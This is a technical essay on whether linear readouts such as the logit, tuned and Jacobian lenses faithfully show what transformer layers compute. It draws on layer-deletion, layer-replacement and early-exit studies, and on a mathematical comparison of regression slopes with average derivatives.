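A linear shortcut misses information from other positions and nonlinear processing at its own position. Yom Din and colleagues partly separated these two omissions in the 24-layer GPT-2. For each attention module, they fitted a linear map that predicts the module's output from the hidden state at the same position. They then ran the model normally up to some layer and replaced attention with these maps in the layers after it. In separate runs, they did the same for the feed-forward networks and for the normalization steps.

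Replacing attention reduced agreement with the model's top word the least. From about layer 7 onward, all three kinds of replacement matched the model's top word more often than the full linear shortcut did.

The attention result is the most useful for judging a baseline. Once linear maps replace attention, the final prediction depends only on the hidden state at one position, which is also the shortcut's only input. The extra agreement must therefore come mainly from nonlinear processing in the feed-forward networks and normalization steps. So in the later two-thirds of this model, the hidden state already contains information about the final prediction that the shortcut misses.

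Yom Din and colleagues speculate that the model has usually finished gathering context in its early layers. That is plausible for their data, but using single sentences makes early completion more likely. They also point out that linearizing the other components may damage attention indirectly, by feeding it increasingly distorted hidden states. The ranking therefore doesn't show that attention is the most linear component.

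### A different matrix for every input

Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, showed that a transformer can be written exactly as a linear system for any one input. Attention, normalization and many activation functions have the form $A(x)\,x$, where the matrix $A(x)$ depends on the input. Golden ran a model on a prompt, froze these matrices at the values they took, and computed the Jacobian of the frozen model. This gives one matrix for each input token, and together they reproduce the final hidden state:

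$$y = \sum_i J_i^{+}(x)\,x_i$$

The relative error was below $10^{-13}$ in models of up to 14 billion parameters. But the matrices are correct only for that prompt, and not even for very similar ones, so they have to be recomputed for each new prompt.

A function can be written exactly as $A(x)\,x$ and still be strongly nonlinear. For example, $f(x) = x^2$ has this form with $A(x) = x$. Freezing $A$ at $x = 3$ gives $A = 3$, which produces the correct output, 9, at $x = 3$, but 12 instead of 16 at $x = 4$. The ordinary derivative at $x = 3$ is 6, and multiplying it by 3 gives 18 instead of 9. Golden found that the ordinary Jacobian also fails to reconstruct a transformer's output.

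An exact match at one input is not by itself evidence of linearity, because for any nonzero vector $x$ and any output $y$, the matrix $yx^\top/\lVert x\rVert^2$ turns $x$ into $y$. Golden's matrices are still informative because they come from the model's own attention patterns and activations on that prompt. An earlier version of the work, Golden's *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), called the property local linearity, but the newer version's term, "pointwise", is less misleading.

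One matrix can serve many inputs better when their individual matrices are more similar. Aubry and colleagues found that the strongest directions of a layer's Jacobian line up across tokens in trained models but not in untrained ones, so training seems to make a shared matrix work better. The alignment concerns only the strongest directions, so the rest of each matrix may still differ across tokens.

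In *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, Yoo (2026) fitted a separate linear map for each hidden state using its 64 nearest neighbors, then replaced the layer's real output with the map's prediction and ran the rest of the model. Tokens with larger prediction errors tended to have larger changes in the model's output. The rank correlation averaged 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models, but only 0.32 in distilgpt2, a compressed version of GPT-2.

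Some correlation is inevitable, since larger disturbances usually have larger effects. But among the tokens that the linear maps fitted worst, the correlation was only 0.06. For those tokens, the size of the error hardly indicates how much the prediction will change.

### From an average to a span or a single input

A high R² over a span of layers shows only that, on similar text, a matrix applied to the early hidden state can predict most of the variation in the later one. Those layers may not use the same information as the matrix. For example, they might copy information about the sentence's subject from an earlier position, while the matrix relies on a correlate of that subject in the current hidden state. The result also doesn't extend to edited hidden states, because the fit depends on the usual distribution of inputs.

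For a single input, the average permits even less. Since R² is an average over positions, it limits how common large errors can be:

$$\text{share of positions with squared error} \ge t\,V \;\;\le\;\; \frac{1-R^2}{t}$$

Here $V$ is the average squared distance of the target from its mean, which is also the average squared error of predicting that mean for every input. With an R² of 0.97, up to 3% of positions could have squared errors as large as $V$. Questions that require an unstated intermediate step are rare in ordinary text, so all of them could fall within that 3%.

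The effect of replacing a layer with a linear map varies widely between tokens. When Balogh replaced the feed-forward network at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium with a linear map, the median token's loss rose by only 0.003, but for one token in 20 it rose by at least 0.45. If the loss is in nats, as is usual, that cuts the probability of the correct next token by more than a third. These tokens can't be identified from the word alone. Balogh listed the words with the largest increases in loss in one set of Wikipedia articles, and their increases in other articles were almost uncorrelated with those in the first set (r = 0.04). A classifier given the hidden state did only slightly better than chance at predicting which positions needed the nonlinearity.

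To use the shortcut as a baseline on Mars-type prompts, a researcher should therefore measure its error on those prompts and compare it with the distribution of errors on ordinary text. An unusually large error shows that the remaining layers do something on those prompts that the average map misses. A small error is harder to interpret, since in llama-160m a correction that accounted for 0.2% of the variance lowered perplexity by 33 points.

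## What skipping layers, deleting them and exiting early add

Fitting a regression leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can also run a model without some of its layers and observe the effect. They usually do this to make models smaller or faster, but each method shares an assumption with a lens.

| Intervention | What takes the place of the skipped layers | Assumption it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting layers | Nothing: the next remaining layer receives the earlier hidden state unchanged | The identity map, as in the logit lens |
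| Replacing a span of layers | One fitted matrix | The linear shortcut |
| Exiting early | A lens, which supplies the prediction for that token | The token's output is already readable |

Skipping or deleting every layer after $\ell$ is the same calculation as applying the logit lens at $\ell$. The shortened model's agreement with the original is therefore the lens's output agreement, so it can't count as separate evidence for the lens. Deleting layers in the middle is more informative, because the remaining layers still process the altered hidden state.

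Men, Xu and colleagues (2024) incidentally provide one such lens score in *ShortGPT*. When they removed the last of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, perplexity on 100 book excerpts rose from 7.60 to 13.37, which is also the logit lens's perplexity one layer before the output. Removing only the last layer's attention gave 7.65, and removing only its feed-forward network gave 12.35. They suggest that this network effectively acts as part of the unembedding.

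### Deletion and multiple-choice tests

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, took the idea of deleting layers partly from logit lens and tuned lens studies, which suggested that hidden states change slowly with depth. To remove $n$ layers, they look for the block whose input and output point in the most similar directions. They measure this at the last token of each text with an angular distance:

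$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 for identical directions and 0.5 for perpendicular ones. The method deletes the block with the smallest average distance and connects its input to the next remaining layer. An optional last step, called healing, trains a small set of added weights on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text.

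Their main test was MMLU, a set of exam questions with four possible answers. As they removed more layers, accuracy stayed nearly flat and then dropped abruptly to about 25%, the level of random guessing. The point of collapse differed between models:

| Model | Share of layers removed at the collapse |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

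Men and colleagues rank layers one at a time by "Block Influence", one minus the average cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. They delete the lowest-ranked layers and don't retrain the model in their main experiments. The table gives the scores they report before and after deletion on MMLU and on XSum, a news summarization test.

| Model | Parameters removed | MMLU | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
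| Llama 2 7B | 27.1% | 45.4 → 44.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.6% | 55.0 → 54.7 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 24.2% | 53.9 → 45.8 | 20.8 → 0.04 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 24.7% | 59.5 → 52.1 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

After deletion, the two smaller models could still answer many exam questions but could hardly write a summary. In another experiment, removing nine layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with less precise weights left its MMLU score at 43% but raised its perplexity from 8.0 to 40.8. These results are compatible because a multiple-choice score depends only on which of the four answers ranks highest, so the probabilities of all other words can change without affecting it. Perplexity is more relevant to a lens because a lens ranks the whole vocabulary.

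*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024) found that deleting layers and swapping neighboring ones, without retraining, preserved 72% to 95% of prediction accuracy, and that models with more layers were more robust. Unlike deletion, swapping tests whether the order of the layers matters. If it matters little, their updates must be at least partly independent. But an accuracy loss of up to 28% from such small changes is too large to treat the layers as an identity map.

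Similar directions before and after a layer, like a high linearity score, may have little to do with what the model has learned. Most current models normalize the input to each attention and feed-forward step but not the running sum, so the hidden state grows with depth while the updates stay about the same size. Men and colleagues show that this brings the cosine similarity between a late layer's input and output close to 1 in a randomly initialized network of this type. *Void in Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work on the "Curse of Depth" for a related explanation of why deep layers are weak, which is that growing variance pushes their derivatives toward the identity.

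### Deletion and reasoning

Gromov and colleagues also tested Llama 2 70B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Performance on both fell as soon as they removed any layers. When they had the model write out its reasoning before answering MMLU questions, accuracy again stayed flat over a wide range of layers removed. Long answers alone therefore don't explain the losses. Gromov and colleagues suggest that deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts.

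Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, examined how much of this loss retraining can undo. They removed 25% of the layers from several models and fine-tuned the shortened models on answers written by the originals. The shortened Llama 3.1 8B kept about 90% of its performance on classification tests, but only 63% on tasks that require writing out a solution. They then retrained all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, which should favor recovery on that test:

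| Model | Intact | 25% of layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% |

Mistral 7B reached only 11.3% after the same retraining, compared with 46.1% when intact.

Some of the errors are elementary. One shortened model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, but then multiplied 32 by 6 to get 364. To test arithmetic without requiring a long answer, Shrestha and colleagues asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Removing a single layer near the middle of Llama 3.1 8B could substantially lower accuracy. Removing 25% of the layers lowered average accuracy across three model families to 29%, and fine-tuning recovered only part of the loss.

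This experiment is the most relevant to lenses, which also read one token at a time. A lens placed before the layers that do the arithmetic skips computation the model needs to predict the next token. If the lens still outputs the right digit, it is either reading a correlate of the answer or doing the arithmetic itself.

More retraining doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B that had half its layers removed and was then retrained on about 94 billion tokens. Removing the layers had cut one-token arithmetic accuracy from 58% to 13%, close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, and retraining did not restore it. The model scored 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score. Shrestha and colleagues consider this evidence only suggestive, because the model's developers chose the layers and training data differently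 and reported better results after further training stages.

One layer can matter a great deal on one task and very little on another. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) reports that when layers were removed one at a time from Qwen3-8B, GSM8K accuracy dropped sharply at certain layers, including 6, 23 and 35, and by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that in Llama and Qwen models, which layers look redundant can change substantially with the objective used to rank them.

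### What the other layers do when one is missing

A benchmark score doesn't reveal how the rest of the model reacts to a missing layer. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured this in Llama 3.1 70B, mostly on ten GSM8K problems. They ran each prompt once normally and once with layer $s$ skipped, then compared the updates of every later layer $l$. With bars marking the second run, the relative change is

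$$\frac{\lVert (h_{l+1}-h_l) - (\bar h_{l+1}-\bar h_l)\rVert}{\lVert h_{l+1}-h_l\rVert}$$

Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed the updates from later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less, but affected the prediction for the current token about as much. Skipping a second-half layer only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top.

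Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the layers mainly refines the next-word prediction, using information already present in the hidden state. That is encouraging for the linear shortcut, which can use only the hidden state at one position. It also fits the earlier finding that linear maps can replace attention in the later layers of GPT-2 with relatively little loss in performance. But those layers still matter for reading the current token, because a set of nearly independent updates can change the answer, and the logit lens leaves all of them out.

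They also used the logit lens to check their conclusion. The KL divergence between the lens's predictions and the model's output began to fall, and their top five words began to match, at about the depth where layers stopped influencing later tokens. The two measurements support each other, but using this result to defend the logit lens would be circular, because that interpretation already assumes the lens reads the hidden state correctly. A follow-up on Qwen 2.5 models, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025), also found underused depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks, but describes its logit lens measures as somewhat unstable.

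Models didn't seem to use deeper layers for harder problems. Csordás and colleagues computed an average layer number, weighting each layer by its effect on later tokens, and found that this average didn't rise with the difficulty of math problems or the number of steps in a factual question. This casts some doubt on the idea that a model answers the Mars question in two stages at successive depths. But the measure counts only effects on later tokens, so it could miss a second step that happens entirely at the position where the model gives its answer.

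### Replacing a span with one matrix

Deleting layers without replacing them can fail because the layers did something essential, or because the next layer was trained on input in a slightly different form. *ReplaceMe* (Shopkhoev, Ali and colleagues, 2025) helps separate these explanations by replacing the deleted layers with a fitted matrix.

Suppose layer $i$ is the last one before the gap and the method removes the next $n$ layers. Write $y$ for the hidden state after layer $i$'s attention step and $m$ for the output of its feed-forward network, both as row vectors, so that $h_i = y + m$. The method looks for the matrix $T$ that makes $y + mT$ as close as possible to $h_{i+n}$. With many tokens stacked as rows of $M$, $Y$ and $H_{i+n}$, the least-squares solution is

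$$T = (M^\top M)^{-1}M^\top(H_{i+n} - Y)$$

The feed-forward network ends by multiplying a vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, so its output is $m = zW$, and $mT = z(WT)$. The method replaces $W$ with $WT$ and deletes the $n$ layers, so the shortened model needs no extra parameters or steps.

Setting $T$ to the identity gives $y + m = h_i$, which is deletion, so deletion is one of the maps the regression can fit. This family of maps is narrower than the linear shortcut's because $T$ acts only on $m$ and leaves $y$ unchanged. Applying a separate matrix to the whole hidden state worked slightly better, reducing perplexity from 15.9 to 13.5.

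Shopkhoev and colleagues removed 25% of Llama 3 8B Instruct's layers and tried several forms of $T$ without retraining the model. They averaged accuracy over six question-answering tests and measured perplexity on a test of predicting the last word of a passage.

| Form of $T$ | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No layers removed | 70% | 3.1 |
| Identity (plain deletion) | 58% | 2,217 |
| Orthogonal (rotations and reflections) | 60% | 701 |
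| Diagonal (rescaling each coordinate) | 62% | 89 |
| Unrestricted, least squares | 62% | 21 |
| Unrestricted, fitted to cosine similarity | 63% | 16 |

Plain deletion raises the average loss by about 6.6 nats per prediction, and the least-squares matrix raises it by about 1.9. So roughly 70% of the damage from deletion came from a mismatch that one matrix can correct. Rescaling alone corrects nearly half. A bad result from plain deletion is therefore stronger evidence against the logit lens than against the linear shortcut or the tuned lens, whose matrices can correct this kind of mismatch.

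Shopkhoev and colleagues report that the shortened model retains about 90% of the original's performance, but this figure makes the replacement look better than it is. Three of the six tests have two answer options and three have four, so guessing would score about 37.5%. The original scores 32.5 points above that and the shortened model about 25, or 77% as much. In a separate comparison over several degrees of compression, replacement scored 64.6% with an eighth of the model removed and 38.6% with half removed, which is hardly better than guessing. Plain deletion scored lower at every level, with 59.9% when an eighth was removed and 30.4% when half was.

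Larger models lost less accuracy from the replacement. At 25% compression, the models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters kept 88%, 92% and 97% of their original accuracy. Accuracy also depended on the text used to fit the matrix. On a science test where the original model scored 93%, the compressed model scored 85.8% with a matrix fitted on general instructions and 89% with one fitted on the test's own training questions. The matrix partly captures what is typical of the fitting text, as a regression-based lens would.

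Changing the training objective helped even more. In Llama 2 7B, Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced a span of layers with $T$, then fine-tuned only $T$ on web text. Perplexity fell from 22.4 to 5.4, compared with 3.4 for the intact model. Retraining the whole shortened model reduced it only slightly further, to 4.9. Some of the gain from fine-tuning $T$ may have come from training on more text, not just from the new objective. Even so, a least-squares map can underestimate how well one matrix can replace a span of layers.

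### Alternating real layers and fitted maps

Yom Din and colleagues also alternated between real layers and fitted matrices in the 24-layer GPT-2, instead of making a single jump to the end. For example, the model can run one layer, replace the next with a matrix, and do this twelve times. It runs twelve real layers in total, the same number as when it runs the first half normally and jumps from there to the output.

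Some of these alternating schemes matched the full model's top word more often than a single jump with the same number of real layers. So a few later layers can recover information that one matrix misses, even when their inputs are approximate. These schemes aren't better lenses for the middle of the network, though, because the later layers add new computation to the readout.

Several replacements in a row need not do as much damage as Salfati found in Mistral 7B, where replacing five blocks added 151 to perplexity. Shopkhoev and colleagues replaced eight layers in an instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B, and perplexity was 9.9 with one matrix, 7.1 with two, 5.9 with four and 6.0 with eight. The two studies used different texts and chose layers differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Poor fits may also explain part of the increase Salfati found, because Salfati had only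 two training tokens per coordinate, while Shopkhoev and colleagues probably had hundreds or more.

### Exiting early

Early exit lets a model spend fewer layers on easy tokens. After each layer, a lens turns the hidden state into word probabilities, and the model stops if the lens is confident enough. The rule that Yom Din and colleagues used compares the two most likely words, with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and stops if

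$$p_1 - p_2 > 0.9\lambda + 0.1\,e^{-4i/N}$$

Here $i$ is the token's position, $N$ is the average input length, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the rule is. The last term makes the rule slightly stricter near the start of a text. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the required gap falls from 0.82 at position 0 to about 0.72 at position $N$. A readout that gives its top two words 82% and 5% would trigger an exit at position $N$ but not at position 0.

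They applied the rule to 24-layer versions of GPT-2 and BERT and varied $\lambda$ until the early predictions matched the full model's top word 95% of the time. Using the fitted map as the lens saved more layers than using the identity:

| Model | Fitted map | Identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 layers (13.8%) | 1.4 layers (5.9%) |
| BERT | 4.8 layers (20%) | 3.5 layers (14.6%) |

The fitted map clearly gives better early readouts, but GPT-2 still needed nearly 21 of its 24 layers on average, so a readout can rarely be trusted to match the final answer until late in the network. The percentages also count only layers and leave out the computation needed to produce a readout. In a model this small, scoring the whole vocabulary takes about four times as many multiplications as running one layer, so checking after every layer would use more computation than it saves.

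Exiting early also complicates text generation. Later tokens normally attend to the hidden states of earlier tokens in every layer, but a token that exits early has no hidden states for the layers it skipped. Results from Csordás and colleagues, who skipped only one layer at a time, suggest that these missing states may do little harm in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B.

Salfati tested early exit on the more recent Mistral 7B without changing the model itself. Each exit had its own normalization and output matrix, which started as copies of the model's and were then trained for 500 steps. The table shows how often each exit matched the full model's top word.

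| Exit after block | Original unembedding | Trained output matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5.5% | 30.2% |
| 23 | 19.6% | 40.4% |
| 27 | 33.7% | 49.4% |

The first column is the logit lens, which does much worse here than in GPT-2. Even with the trained matrices, exiting early made predictions much worse. When Salfati required 95% confidence, the model saved only 6.4% of its computation and perplexity rose from 11.3 to 15.6. At 50% confidence, it saved 26.9% and perplexity reached 47.1. The early exits often assigned high probability to wrong words. Better training would probably reduce this overconfidence, because Salfati trained on only about 8,000 tokens and each output matrix has more than 130 million weights.

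Models trained for early exit are a separate case because their training rewards them for making their answers readable early. Salfati also fine-tuned the model's own layers with a loss that combined the final prediction's error with half of the early prediction's error. A short run with very little data improved agreement by only 0.2%. With 10,000 steps on 866,000 tokens, agreement reached 35% to 53% across Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and TinyLlama 1.1B. An early readout may then be faithful to the trained model, but it doesn't show when the original model reached its answer.

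In either case, a lens judged by early exit scores better the earlier it predicts the output, so on the Mars prompt an early "red" would score better than the intermediate step "Mars".

### From removable layers to a faithful lens

Layer deletion seems to offer an argument for trusting lenses:

1. The model performs almost as well without certain layers.
2. Those layers therefore contribute almost nothing.
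3. The hidden state before them therefore already contains what the hidden state after them contains.
4. A lens that skips them therefore shows what the model has computed.

The starting observation is often true only on average, and because most tokens in ordinary text are fairly easy, an average can hide a small number of severe failures. A deletion that ruins 1% of next-word predictions would hardly affect a one-word test. But if errors are independent and a math solution has 100 tokens that must all be correct, only 37% of solutions would still be correct. The one-token arithmetic results also show that accumulated errors aren't the whole problem. To defend a lens reading on a particular prompt, a researcher needs to know what the deletion does on that prompt.

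A small effect on the output also doesn't mean that a layer contributes little, because other layers may do the same work. Suppose that "red" and "blue" start with equal scores and two layers each add 3 points to "red". The intact model gives "red" a probability of 99.8%. Removing just one layer lowers this to 95%, but removing both lowers it to 50%. Testing the layers separately would therefore make each one look unnecessary. This kind of redundancy could explain why MMLU accuracy stays flat for a long stretch and then collapses abruptly, although other explanations are possible.

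Later layers may also compensate for a missing earlier layer by changing their own updates. Csordás and colleagues measured large changes in later updates after skipping early layers, which is consistent with compensation, but they measured only the size of each change, not whether it helps or harms the prediction. Skipping layers in the second half changed later updates little, so strong compensation is less likely there.

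Retraining breaks the argument more directly, because the model that performs well is no longer the model under study. Gromov and colleagues tried the simple method of removing the deepest layers except the last. Without retraining, Llama 2 70B's accuracy quickly dropped to near chance. With retraining, it was nearly as high as when they chose the layers more carefully. They argue that retraining mainly repairs the connection between the layers on either side of the gap and doesn't teach the model anything new. That is plausible for question answering, since a single fitted matrix worked in *ReplaceMe*. It is less plausible for GSM8K, where the shortened Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 0.9% to 51.5% after training on similar problems.

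Even if a model gives the same output on a particular prompt when a span of layers is removed and nothing else is changed, the hidden states before and after that span could differ in ways that the later layers ignore or correct. If the hidden states are also nearly identical, a lens will give almost the same readout from both. The two readouts are then equally faithful, but both could be misleading. The logit lens is guaranteed to be right about the output only at the last layer, which deletion studies usually have to keep.

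A successful replacement by a fitted matrix supports even less, because the matrix may reach the same result in another way. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which they take as a sign that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. But the smaller model plays no part in the larger one's computation, so the maps' predictions rely only on shared correlations.

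Deletion is better at exposing a lens's problems than at supporting the lens. If removing a span of layers, or replacing it with the best available matrix, changes the answer on a prompt, the span probably does something there that the map leaves out. A researcher can check this by running the shortened model, without retraining, on the prompts chosen for the lens and recording the KL divergence at the answer token. For a tuned lens or a linear shortcut, replacing the span is a better check than deleting it, since deletion can change the answer merely by giving the next layer input at the wrong scale.

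## Why a regression map and an average derivative can disagree

A matrix fitted by least squares to replace skipped layers can rely on correlations that those layers never use. The Jacobian lens is meant to avoid this by using derivatives, which measure how the output responds when one hidden state changes and everything else stays fixed. The two methods give the same matrix under idealized conditions, but they can differ in a real transformer because hidden states don't follow a Gaussian distribution and the output also depends on other positions.

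### What the Jacobian lens averages

The definition in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and, through attention, reaches later positions. It can therefore alter the final hidden state at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For each pair of positions, the derivatives form a Jacobian:

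$$D_{t\to t'} = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}$$

Gurnee and colleagues average $D_{t\to t'}$ over pairs of positions with $t' \ge t$ and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text similar to pretraining data. The result is the lens matrix $J_\ell$, which is $A$ in the formula that all four lenses share.

The derivatives from one prompt reflect both the model's general tendency to say a word and how it uses the concept in that particular text. Averaging the derivatives across prompts is meant to keep only the general tendency.

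*REVEAL* (2026), which applies the lens to records of AI agents at work, points out that the released code sums over later positions instead of averaging. If every pair of positions counts equally and all prompts have the same length, the sum and the average differ only by a constant factor, which the normalization removes.

A linear shortcut predicts the final hidden state only at the same position, while the full lens also includes effects on later positions. In a 128-token prompt, only 128 of the 8,256 position pairs with $t' \ge t$, or 1.6%, have $t' = t$. The shortcut's closest counterpart is therefore the "self-only" variant from Gurnee and colleagues, which keeps only those pairs. They report that their qualitative results hold across such variants. To match the full lens, a regression would have to predict the average of the current and later final states. Gurnee and colleagues' default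 lens for Sonnet 4.5 targets the penultimate layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier, so a regression compared with it should have the same target.

### When the two slopes are equal

Assume for now that the target is a function $f$ of the hidden state $h$ alone. Let $h$ have density $p$, mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and define the score $s(h) = \nabla \log p(h)$, which describes how the density changes around $h$. Yan and colleagues connect the average derivative to regression by integrating by parts:

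$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\right] = \int \frac{\partial f_i}{\partial h_j}\,p\,dh = -\int f_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial h_j}\,dh = -\mathbb{E}\big[f_i(h)\,s_j(h)\big]$$

The boundary term disappears if $f$ times $p$ goes to zero far from the mean. A Gaussian has the score $s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$, and substituting this gives

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(h)(h-\mu)^\top\big]\Sigma^{-1} = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h),h)\,\Sigma^{-1} = W^*$$

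Here $J_f$ is the Jacobian of $f$, and $W^*$ is the least-squares slope with unlimited data. This result, known as Stein's lemma, holds even for strongly nonlinear functions, as long as the inputs are Gaussian.

A regression map and an average derivative can have the same slope and still give different readouts, because regression also fits a constant and the Jacobian lens has none. In the earlier example of a coordinate that takes the values 9, 10 and 11 while the later layers add 5, both slopes are 1. For an input of 10, regression predicts 15 and the Jacobian lens gives 10. Two lenses with the same matrix can therefore rank different words first. The missing constant probably accounts for part of the Jacobian lens's low agreement with the output.

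### Inputs that are not Gaussian

For other distributions, Yan and colleagues split the score into the Gaussian expression and a remainder $r(h)$, which is zero only if $h$ is Gaussian:

$$s(h) = -\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu) + r(h), \qquad W^* - \mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)]\big)\,r(h)^\top\Big]$$

The right-hand side is also zero if $f$ is linear, whatever the input distribution. This kind of gap can therefore occur only when $f$ is nonlinear and the inputs are non-Gaussian.

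The regression slope and the average derivative can differ greatly for $f(x) = x^3$. The derivative is $3x^2$, so its average is $3\mathbb{E}[x^2]$, while the regression slope is $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/\mathbb{E}[x^2]$ for inputs that are symmetric around zero.

| Distribution of $x$ | Average derivative | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Standard normal | 3 | 3 |
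| Laplace with variance 1 (heavier tails) | 3 | 6 |

In one dimension, the regression slope is itself a weighted average of derivatives:

$$W^* = \int f'(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_u^\infty (x-\mu)\,p(x)\,dx$$

For a normal distribution, the weight $w$ equals the density $p$, so the two averages coincide. For the uniform distribution, $w(u) = \tfrac34(1-u^2)$, which is zero at the ends of the interval, where $x^3$ is steepest. With heavy tails, regression gives extreme inputs more weight than their frequency warrants. (The uniform case falls outside Yan and colleagues' formula, which requires a smooth density that is positive everywhere. Its sharp edges leave a boundary term that their derivation assumes away.)

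Heavy-tailed hidden states are the realistic case for transformers. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the least-squares interpretation because outlier coordinates make hidden states far from Gaussian. This is a good reason not to assume that the slopes match, but it doesn't establish how much they differ, which also depends on how nonlinear the later layers are along the outlier directions.

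Yan and colleagues estimated the errors layer by layer in Qwen3-8B. The error left by the best affine map and the gap due to non-Gaussian inputs both shrank as the source layer approached the target layer, as did the lens's measured total error. In their view, this supports their theory and explains why the lens does badly in early layers.

The trend is weak evidence, because near the output little computation remains and almost any two sensible linear maps will agree. There is also a problem with how they calculate the total. They add a squared error in the predicted hidden state to a squared difference between matrices, and these have different units. If $\bar J$ is the average derivative and $B = W^* - \bar J$, the correct total for a lens with the best possible constant is

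$$\mathbb{E}\big\lVert f(h)-\mathbb{E}[f(h)]-\bar J(h-\mu)\big\rVert^2 = \varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(B\,\Sigma\,B^\top\big)$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{lin}}^2$ is the error of the best affine map. The covariance $\Sigma$ matters a great deal here. In models where one direction holds most of the variance, a tiny difference between the matrices along that direction can produce most of the error.

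A regression map can sometimes predict the effect of changing the hidden state better than the average derivative does. Suppose $x$ is always close to −1 or +1, and let $f(x) = \tanh(10x)$. The function is almost flat at both values, so the average derivative is practically zero, while the regression slope is about 1. Changing $x$ from −1 to +1 raises the output by about 2, as the regression slope predicts. A lens based on derivatives would give this feature almost no weight, even though the output depends on it completely.

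### Information at other positions

The target $y$ depends on the hidden state $h$ and also on $c$, the hidden states at the same layer for all the other positions that can affect $y$, so it can be written as $y = g(h, c)$. A derivative with respect to $h$ holds $c$ fixed, but a regression on ordinary text cannot, because $h$ and $c$ come from the same text and vary together.

If $h$ and $c$ are jointly Gaussian, applying Stein's lemma to both at once gives

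$$\mathrm{Cov}(y,h) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(h) + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)$$

Multiplying by the inverse covariance of $h$ gives the regression slope:

$$W^* = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial h}\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial c}\right]\mathrm{Cov}(c,h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

The extra term is the average effect of the other positions multiplied by the slope of a regression of $c$ on $h$. The regression map therefore combines the effect of $h$ with the effect of anything elsewhere in the text that $h$ helps predict. This is called omitted-variable bias, and it remains even if every layer is linear and every hidden state is Gaussian.

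Consider a model that copies a number $w$ from an earlier position to its output. The current hidden state holds $v = w + \text{noise}$, where the noise is independent of $w$ and has the same variance, and the model never uses $v$. The average derivative with respect to $v$ is 0. The regression slope is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)} = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\sigma^2} = 0.5$$

and the regression explains half of the variance in the output, although changing $v$ would do nothing. With a tenth as much noise variance, the slope rises to 0.91, and a reader of the map would have even more reason to think that the model relies on $v$.

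This limits how far Yan and colleagues' theorem applies to the lens. They treat the average of the current and later final states as a function of $h$ alone. As $h$ changes, the typical context $c$ changes with it, so the slope of that function includes the context's indirect effect. The lens averages derivatives that exclude this effect. The theorem is correct for their function, but that function's derivatives match the lens's only if the context has no effect or is unrelated to $h$.

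The Jacobian lens has one direction for each vocabulary token, so it has none for a word such as "photosynthesis" that spans several tokens. To cover such words, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. For each word, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would appear, averaged the hidden states at the last position, subtracted the overall mean and multiplied by the inverse covariance. The result is essentially a regression direction for "the next word is $w$". They justify it with Stein's lemma, but note that hidden states aren't Gaussian and that the next word depends on more than one hidden state.

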